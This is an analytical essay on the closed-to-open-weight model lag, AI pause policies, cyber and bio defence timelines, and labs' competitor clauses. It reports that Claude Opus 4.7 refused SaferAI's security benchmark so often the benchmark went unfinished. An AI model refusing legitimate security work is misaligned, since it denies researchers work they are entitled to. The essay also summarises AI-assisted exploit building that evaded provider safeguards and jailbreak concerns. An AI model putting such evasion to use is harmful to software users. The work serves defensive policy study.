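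These results assume that the safeguards already work. Scaling commitments mostly call for a deployment pause when they do not, and then the calculation changes a great deal. Suppose the developer needs six months to build its safeguards. It can release the model now without them or wait until they are ready. Even if theta is zero, waiting gains:

months gained by waiting for safeguards = min(L, p)

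| Lag | Unprotected if released at once | Unprotected if withheld for six months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 months | 11 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 0 months | 6 months |

When a company's safeguards are weak, a longer lag makes pausing the release more valuable, because nobody else offers the capability in the meantime. The company therefore cannot justify releasing early by arguing that a pause would barely slow its followers. If the lag is four months, its release would give attackers the capability four months sooner.

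Real safeguards fall between the two cases. Anthropic said in June that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It added that someone would probably find one eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and to catch the rest through monitoring, for which it required customers' data to be kept for 30 days. If safeguards of this kind stop 90% of attempts, four months of them prevent about as much misuse as 3.6 months of perfect safeguards.

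### Pausing training

A training pause gives up some of the company's lead. While the company stands still, the follower keeps going at a speed of 1 − θ, so:

remaining lead = L − (1 − θ) × p

With a four-month lag and a theta of zero, a company that pauses for six months ends up two months behind the open-weight developer. If theta is 0.5, the company keeps one month of its lead, and if theta is 1, it keeps all four. With theta at zero, the same pause leaves the company five months behind if the lag is one month, but still a year ahead if the lag is 18 months.

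The longest a company can pause without falling behind is L ÷ (1 − θ), the point at which its remaining lead reaches zero. For a four-month lag, that is four months if θ is zero and just under six if θ is 0.3. Anthropic's current delay of at least six weeks is well within this limit, since six weeks would use up between 1 and 1.4 months of a four-month lead.

The remaining lead matters for misuse because defenders usually need a capable model to work with. During a deployment pause, they can start at month 0 with the model the company is withholding. During a training pause, that model doesn't exist yet, so their twelve months begin later. The table compares two six-month pauses with a four-month lag.

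| Theta | Unprotected after a deployment pause | Unprotected after a training pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 8 months |

With a theta of 1, the training pause delays the whole sequence by six months but leaves the length of the unprotected period unchanged. With a theta of zero, the pause lengthens that period, because the open-weight model arrives on its original date and defenders have had no head start. The comparison somewhat understates the value of training pauses, since defenders can do general work, such as updating old software, without the new model. A company worried only about misuse should still usually prefer to finish the model, lock it down and share it with defenders. The main reasons to pause training are the risk of weight theft and dangers inside the company, including loss of control.

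The calculation also assumes that a follower keeps the same speed until it reaches the frontier. It might slow down once there is nobody ahead to learn from, which would leave the paused company with more of its lead.

### One company or all of them

When one company pauses alone, other closed developers matter as well as open-weight ones. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable closed model after two months. If the rival's safeguards are weak, misusers will use that model instead of waiting for the open-weight one, so the careful company's safeguards protect for two months instead of four. Followers can also learn from the rival's model, so only the first two months of the pause slow them down. With a theta of 0.5 during those months, a six-month pause delays the open-weight model by one month. If all the closed developers paused together, the delay would be three months.

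*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the February 2026 rewrite, rejects unilateral slowdowns on similar grounds. Its author, who helped devise scaling policies in 2023, writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. According to the essay, the old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers, which it could do in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by doing something equally drastic. In the illustration, with a theta of 0.3, a company needs a lead of almost 17 months to still be ahead after a two-year training pause, and every recent estimate of the lag is shorter.

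The author also doubts that a company could effectively warn the world by pausing alone at present, because it may be unable either to show that its model is safe or to convince others that it is dangerous. Pausing in that "grey zone" would look like crying wolf, though the author allows that a lone pause could be the best option in some future situation. The author works at the company that would be disadvantaged by pausing, but a four-month lag supports the same conclusion for any long pause.

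*RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 post by an Anthropic researcher, set out an earlier plan in which companies would adopt scaling policies first and governments would then make them compulsory. It described the policies as pauses with a built-in condition for resuming, and predicted that making them compulsory would be easy once most developers had signed up and a few were pressing ahead without them. One commenter objected that, until governments acted, a less careful competitor could ignore the policies or publish a weaker version. Another proposed that each company write separate rules for acting alone and for acting under an agreement, which is roughly the division Anthropic adopted in 2026.

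Support for coordinating the pace of AI development grew during 2026. In June, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the top companies to work out a coordinated way to pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes OpenAI as wanting to pace development.

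When labs pause together, closed rivals no longer limit how long the pause can last, but open-weight developers still do. If theta rises to 0.5 because followers have no new closed models to learn from, a four-month lead lasts for eight months of paused training and a seven-month lead for fourteen. After that, open-weight developers would set the frontier. An understanding among the biggest labs does not bind them, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after the September statements.

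Shared safeguards are easier to justify than shared pauses. In the example with the two-month rival, proper safeguards on the rival's model restore two months of protection without either company having to withhold anything from honest customers.

### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration counts months of exposure, but the risk in each month depends on how likely someone is to attempt an attack and succeed. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.5% in each unprotected month, eight months would carry a risk of about 3.9% and two months about 1%. If the monthly chance were a hundred times smaller, cutting exposure from eight months to two would reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, and few people would accept a long pause for that.

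It also ignores what the public loses when a company withholds a model. Hua's results suggest that programmers lost little, by one measure, during 19 days without Fable 5. That measure is crude, since the developers themselves approved 95% of the changes in a sample that Hua checked, and a better model might have produced better code without affecting approvals. The loss could also be much larger in medicine or science, or for people securing their own software.

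Having several followers makes the lag shorter and less predictable than having one. Suppose each follower is equally likely to arrive at any time between three and nine months. A single follower arrives after six months on average, but the first of three independent followers arrives after four and a half. Having several followers also reduces the time a pause gains. Suppose one follower would arrive at month 4 with a theta of 1 and another at month 5 with a theta of 0. A six-month pause delays the first until month 10, but the second still arrives at month 5, so the pause gains only one month.

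Month 0 is hard to identify as well. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution and, more than nine months later, still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a large randomised trial and other work. A developer that waits for such evidence may go without safeguards for much of the lag, but one that acts early may restrict a model that was never dangerous.

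Safeguards may also have benefits that outlast the lag. The same essay credits the scaling policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models far harder to jailbreak for weapons-related uses, which took work from many teams with other priorities. The author is unsure whether this was worth the effort but expects the experience to help against more serious misuse later. Safeguarding a capability that open-weight models will match in four months can still be useful practice for safeguarding one that they will take longer to match.

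Finally, governments may intervene before the unprotected period ends. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and lead to a ban on open-weight models. The post concedes that bioterrorism attempts are rare and AI progress is fast, so a small attack might not happen in time to serve as a warning. A ban would also come too late for models already released.

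## Using the lag to build defences

The worked illustration used an invented defence time of twelve months. Real defence times range from days for a web browser to years for a vaccine. Defenders in some fields can therefore finish within the open-closed lag, while in others the lag gives them only a head start.

### From diffusion to adaptation buffers

The case for using the lag to prepare started with the economics of training. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of better chips and algorithms. Any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach, so more developers reach it. The biggest spenders can also train better models than before, so they usually discover a dangerous ability first. They recommend that governments prepare for wider access to that ability by building defences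 or, for the worst abilities, trying to limit their spread.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on preparation and defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation therefore includes measures that make attacks with a model less harmful, but not measures that keep the model from attackers. The paper argues that controlling access to AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Its framework covers measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against ransomware, for example, a patched server is a defence and a working backup is a remedy.

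In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the preparation time an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Only a few developers with enormous computing clusters can reach the frontier, but a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper until a gaming chip is enough. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

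Toner allows a couple of years for that fall in cost, but Epoch AI found that frontier performance reaches home hardware within a year. The buffer can still be longer than the open-closed lag, because it starts when people can clearly foresee the capability:

adaptation buffer = months of warning before the closed model + open-closed lag

Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the time available to build defences by delaying wide availability or by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. A deployment pause is an example of the first approach, but the evidence on distillation suggests that a company gains little time by pausing alone. The benefit of earlier warning doesn't depend on how followers train their models, so forecasting may be the easier way to gain a month.

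The lag is useful only if defenders get access to a model before attackers do, know what to fix, and can finish fixing it before an equally capable open-weight model is released. Hacking is the only danger for which all three conditions have been tested in practice.

### The head start with Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, in effect pausing deployment for everyone else. Willison lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

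Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the restriction by saying that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that other developers would soon have equally capable ones. By 22 May, the date of the update, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000, of which 400 were high or critical.

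Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows what a well-prepared defender can do with early access. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws Mozilla had found with an early version of the model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in the whole month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Firefox's technology chief, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes these results to both more capable models and Mozilla's better techniques for steering them and filtering out false alarms.

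Selected defenders got access first, but they could have had it up to six weeks sooner, since Anthropic's staff had the model, or possibly an earlier version, from 24 February. Earlier access could have lengthened the buffer without delaying any follower, though Anthropic presumably needed some of that time to find out what the model could do.

### More flaws than fixes

Glasswing moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to repairing them. For open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75 of them.

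The backlog was much larger by November. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November and entered 7,349 of them in its public ledger. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 193.

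The count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the results damning. Between 8 September and 2 November, total findings grew by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but its figures match Anthropic's.

These figures understate the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's analysis, notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, including those fixed by maintainers who never answered the report. Neither number covers what partners such as Microsoft repaired in their own products. Many reports were also recent, as Anthropic had added more than half of the ledger's unfixed entries since 8 September.

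Patching is slow even by the higher count. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, so 629 patches in seven months left about 4,450. At that rate, about 90 a month, clearing them would take roughly four years. Some will not need a fix, which would shorten the queue, but Anthropic is still adding to it.

The head start was too short for open-source defenders to finish, though the open model that ended it, GLM-5.3, may not be able to find everything Mythos Preview did. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived." On 8 September, the ledger listed 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings. If it was undercounting fixes then as it did in November, the real number was perhaps 600.

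Knowing which flaws to fix has also been hard. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of known flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. This could mean either that most of the flaws were unimportant or that developers fixed them before anyone could attack.

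Maintainers' experiences differ widely. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six more were of low severity. By contrast, *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 well-documented reports about the code-analysis tool radare2, with no false positives found. But radare2 is one person's hobby project, and its rules call for fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, whereas Mozilla had more than 100 developers working for about two months to deal with fewer flaws.

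AI has not removed this shortage of labour. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under varying instructions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small and demanding, and companies have done better with their own code. Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers had paid staff and did not have to wait for a volunteer to accept the change.

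### The Firefox study

Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before the updated browser reaches users. Security researchers call the time between the fix's publication and the update's arrival the patch gap. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it can't hide the changed code in the same way.

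In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap. They imitated an unsophisticated attacker with little money. For each Firefox version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on release day. An attack succeeded if merely opening a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The team didn't trigger safeguards at any provider, including Z.ai, though the team had described the work as a security exercise.

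The $1,000 covers only the final attack, while the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A real attacker would need some of that preparation, at least until somebody shared the tools. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them.

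The study still changes what we can expect from a head start. Mozilla had used early access to Mythos Preview about as well as anyone, yet within six months an open-weight model could break into its browser. Removing old flaws doesn't protect users in the days between each new fix and the update that contains it.

Keeping source code private protects software only partially. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight complete attacks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Ament and colleagues have not tried this with open-weight models but expect the danger to grow as those models improve.

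### Browsers, hospitals and industrial equipment

A simple model shows how much faster updates help. Suppose a browser's developers publish fixes evenly over time and ship an update every T days, and that an attacker needs e days to turn a fix into an attack. If each fix goes into the next update:

average days of exposure per fix = (T − e)² ÷ 2T

If an attacker needs two days, a four-week update cycle exposes users for 12 days on average, and a weekly cycle for just under two. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the average for a weekly cycle rises to three days. These are minimums, since fixes can miss an update and users take time to install one. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow.

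Most organisations are much slower to patch. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are already known to be using. Including the two weeks it takes to write a patch, a typical serious flaw takes a little over three months from report to repair. That fits within a lag of four to seven months, but half of cases take longer than the median, and somebody has to find and check the flaw first.

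Hospitals find patching especially hard because they can't easily switch systems off. Axios notes that staff often need to test a patch for crashes and that many fixes require downtime. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, according to the UK's National Audit Office. Microsoft had released the relevant fix almost two months earlier. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, makes the same point about AI, saying that hospitals can't adapt within a week as ransomware gangs can.

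Industrial equipment takes even longer to secure. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, says that operators often have to schedule a shutdown days or weeks ahead. It also says that such equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. If a manufacturer no longer supplies fixes for a controller, the defence time is how long the operator needs to replace or isolate it.

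For slow organisations, the lag helps with existing flaws far more than with new ones. A hospital that takes 87 days to install fixes could clear its known flaws during a four-month lag. But once attackers have an open-weight model that can turn a fix into an exploit in two days, each new fix leaves the hospital exposed for about 85 days. To be protected, it needs to install fixes much faster or withstand attacks on flaws it hasn't yet fixed. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as stricter default settings, a second login step and detailed logs. A hospital can probably put some of these in place within four months, so they are a better use of a short lag than trying to patch everything.

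### Why biology takes longer

The fastest new vaccine so far, Pfizer-BioNTech's for COVID-19, took just under eleven months, from the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 to UK authorisation that December. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, aims to cut the time to 100 days.

Even if a vaccine took only 100 days to develop, developers could not complete it during the lag, because the count starts when scientists identify the pathogen. For a new weapon, that may be after people fall ill. Defenders with early access to a closed model can't tell which pathogen an attacker will choose, but they can prepare more generally. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, factories that can scale up quickly, better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. Stockpiles look like the quickest of these,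 because the equipment already exists.

Screening of DNA orders has also been slow to improve. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the checking software often missed them. Software suppliers then upgraded their tools, and the upgraded versions caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The project began in 2023 and its results appeared in *Science* in October 2025, so the repair took at most two years. This was an unusually easy case because there were few suppliers and software could fix the problem.

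Rules that require screening take longer to have an effect. The US framework of April 2024 applied to buyers with federal research funding and gave suppliers until October 2026 to start checking the shortest sequences it covered. That is a planned defence time of two and a half years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, so the original timetable was never tested.

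The warning about biological weapons came early. Toner judged that it was already clearly foreseeable that models would be able to help novices make known pathogens, citing an early 2025 OpenAI report that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. By December 2026, defenders had therefore had more than a year and a half of warning, much longer than any measured lag between open and closed models.

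Defenders may also have run out of time. Open-weight models long ago surpassed the general ability of Claude Opus 4, the first model released under ASL-3. If Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, which Anthropic never established, an equally dangerous open-weight model may already exist. Without public tests of the relevant laboratory skills, nobody outside the companies can say how much time is left.

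### Wasted time and unequal access

Sceptics can point out that defenders often fail to use the time they get. In July 2026, AISI warned that defenders had a short window before the latest hacking abilities might become available without safeguards. Three months later, Moody's published its 87-day median for flaws that attackers were already using. If organisations are that slow to deal with known dangers, they may not act much faster in response to a forecast.

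Some defenders did speed up. The security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Oracle said it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. The defenders who sped up seem to be those with staff and control over their own code. A company that withholds a model could therefore make better use of the time by deciding in advance which defenders need help and paying for the work. Toner accepts that even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, but prefers this approach to trying to prevent the spread of capabilities indefinitely.

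Early access also favours a few firms. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which got a powerful model that their smaller competitors could not buy. Starting with them makes sense for security, because a fix in Windows or a widely used web browser also protects people outside the programme. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic was expanding the programme in June. In October, Anthropic let open-source projects request scans themselves, which is how radare2 got its 372 reports.

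However, most small defenders, including volunteer maintainers, needed money and people to repair flaws rather than access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, which mainly pay for finding flaws, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. A later partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation helps maintainers sort through bug reports, but the November backlog suggests that too little of the support was still going to repairs.

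### Open-weight models as defensive tools

Defenders left out of a restricted programme can still use open-weight models. When attackers breached Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help investigate the breach and defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more.

Defenders have practical reasons to choose open-weight models. Safeguards that block attackers can also block people doing legitimate security work, since both may ask how to exploit a flaw. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Anthropic has a programme that relaxes some safeguards for verified security professionals, but a company in the middle of a breach may not have time to apply. Axios' *China's new open-source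 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry considered GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work. Cisco has published its own open-weight models that search code for flaws.

The same article describes users of Russian-language hacking forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities. For software already in use, Papadatos has the stronger case. If attackers and defenders receive a model on the same day, the attackers are usually ready first, because they can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while defenders still have to write a fix, test it and get it installed.

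The balance between attackers and defenders could shift toward defenders for new software, which developers can check before anyone uses it. Defenders also benefit if they get an open-weight model before the public does, as Z.ai's security partners did with GLM-5.3, according to Axios. But the partners got it two weeks early, which is about as long as maintainers take to patch one serious flaw and leaves no time for users to install the patch.

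### Defence times against current lags

The table compares these defence times with the lag. The times are not strictly comparable with each other, because some cover a single repair and others a whole programme. There is no reliable estimate of the lag for biology, so the table uses Epoch AI's four-month estimate for general ability as a rough guide.

| Domain | Defence time | Current lag | Can defenders finish within the lag? |
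|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, existing flaws | About 2 months for the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 | 4–7 months | Largely, for flaws the closed model can find |
| Browsers, each new fix | Up to a week to ship, plus installation | None: GLM-5.3 needs 12–48 hours per attack | No, unless updates ship faster |
| Volunteer-run open-source software | About 4 years to clear the November backlog at the pace so far | 4–7 months | No |
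| Organisations installing fixes for flaws under attack | Median of 87 days | 4–7 months | Often for existing flaws, not for new ones |
| Hospitals | More than 8 weeks for many in 2017 | 4–7 months | Possibly for known flaws |
| Industrial equipment | Days or weeks to schedule a shutdown, 10–15 years for normal replacement | 4–7 months | Only where a fix or isolation is possible |
| DNA screening software | Up to 2 years for the 2025 upgrade | Unknown; 4 months for general ability | No |
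| US DNA screening rules | 2.5 years as planned in 2024 | Unknown; 4 months for general ability | No |
| Vaccine for a new pathogen | Just under 11 months at best, from genome to first authorisation | Unknown; 4 months for general ability | No |

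## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

Many defenders need longer than the open-closed lag to prepare, so an open-weight model will often match a closed model's dangerous ability before those defenders are ready. The closed developer must then decide whether to keep paying for safeguards that attackers can avoid by switching to the open model. Those safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Several companies have written clauses that let them consider rivals' models when making this decision.

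### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small team attempting a biological attack would succeed 5% of the time with help from a new model without working safeguards.

| Baseline | Chance of success under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
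|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4 percentage points |
| Best models of 2023 | 1.2% | 3.8 points |
| The company's previous model | 3% | 2 points |
| A competitor's open-weight model | 4.5% | 0.5 points |

The new model adds eight times as much risk by the first measure as by the last.

The first two baselines are fixed, so a model that counts as dangerous against either of them today will still count as dangerous next year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace world-leading specialists (there may be only hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best models of 2023.

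A company's previous model is a sensible baseline for deciding whether a new one needs new safeguards. AISI used this baseline in 2024 when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a company that only compared each model with the one before could miss a large increase in capability that built up over many small ones.

The lag affects marginal risk when the baseline is a competitor's model. In the example, the closed model's marginal risk falls to zero once an open-weight model also gives attackers a 5% chance. A capability threshold that uses this baseline therefore stops applying after the lag, whether that is three months or 18.

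Other industries rarely compare themselves with competitors in this way, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. European transport regulators do use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. A regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because a competitor had more passenger deaths. The closest parallel in the brief is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

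### The clauses of six companies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account. Anthropic has since replaced its clause on competitors, and OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework in August 2026. The table gives Anthropic's current wording and the wording GovAI collected for the other companies.

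| Company and version | Wording | What a competitor's model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Whether the company must delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Safeguards for a model above the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Abilities not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Security of the weights |
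| Meta, February 2025 | The threat "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether the model crosses the threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Compares with existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | Whether the model crosses the threshold |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Whether the model crosses the threshold |

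Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a new model with existing tools when they decide whether it is dangerous. If an open-weight model already gives attackers the same help, the new model may never cross the threshold, and the company then has no safeguard to lower and no change to announce. Meta's wording is the narrowest. Read literally, it covers only the first model to make an attack possible, because attackers wouldn't need any later model of equal ability. Amazon's wording is vaguer, since it gives internet search as its example of an existing tool and doesn't mention rival models.

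OpenAI measures its threshold against a fixed baseline and lets competitors affect only the safeguards it requires above that threshold. Before lowering those safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. The requirement to stay more protective is easy to meet when the rival model is open-weight, because almost any safeguard on a closed model is stronger.

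Anthropic's clause grew broader over time. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It could do so because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

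Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it removed that line in September. It still says some of its measures have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

### Open-weight models as the stated baseline

Of the six companies, only Microsoft explicitly mentions open-weight models in its baseline. Google DeepMind refers to public models with "weaker security", which implicitly includes open-weight models because their weights have no security.

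The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, also treats open models as a special case. Williams and colleagues, one of whom was a vice-chair in drafting the code, write that its Commitment 6 appears to let companies judge security risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for the safety measures in Commitment 5, such as safeguards against misuse.

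It makes sense to treat security and safeguards differently. A rival's open-weight model removes most of the reason for guarding a developer's own weights, but less of the reason for refusing dangerous requests. Anyone able to steal weights could download and run the open model instead, whereas some people refused by a chat site will not switch to it.

Even for security, a company can justify relaxing its protections only if the open-weight model matches its closed model in every dangerous skill. A company that compared only general ability could have relaxed its security too early when Kimi K3 came out, because that model was much further behind at attacking browsers than in general ability.

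### Anthropic's competitor clauses

Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite by arguing that if one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. It adds that the paused company would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models, and concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen." At current lags, the argument is much stronger against a two-year pause than against a six-week one.

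Appendix A of the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

1. Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
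2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
3. A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The two delay clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses only the biological weapons threshold triggers neither clause, however large Anthropic's lead. Anthropic has separately promised to keep its ASL-3 protections for known chemical and biological weapons. That promise does not depend on competitors, so it still applies if another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model.

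Anthropic gives no number of months for "soon" or for "a significant lead". The number matters because a training pause uses up the lead that makes it compulsory. Let L be the company's lead over its nearest competitor, m the smallest lead it still counts as significant, and theta (θ) the months a follower loses for each month the leader pauses. Then:

longest required delay = (L − m) ÷ (1 − θ)

| Lead | m = 3, θ = 0 | m = 3, θ = 0.3 | m = 6, θ = 0 | m = 6, θ = 0.3 |
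|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | About 4 months | None | None |
| 18 months | 15 months | About 21 months | 12 months | About 17 months |

Anthropic would have to accept a long delay on either reading if its lead were 18 months, but it could reasonably call a three-month lead insignificant and carry on. At six months, which is within the range of most measured open-closed lags, whether it must delay depends on how long a lead has to be to count as significant, which the company has not specified.

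Anthropic's nearest competitor is usually another closed developer and is rarely more than a few months away, so the first clause might never apply even if open-weight models were 18 months behind.

The second clause could still apply, and the open-closed lag matters more to it. Suppose OpenAI and Google had highly capable models and could show that they had contained the risk. If open-weight developers were 18 months behind, they would probably not count as competitors who will "soon" have such a model, and Anthropic would have to match OpenAI's and Google's protection or wait. If they were three months behind, they would count, but they could hardly show that they had contained the risk. Anthropic's recommendations at this threshold include protecting the weights against state-backed thieves, which a developer cannot do after publishing them. One such developer would be enough to release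 Anthropic from the clause.

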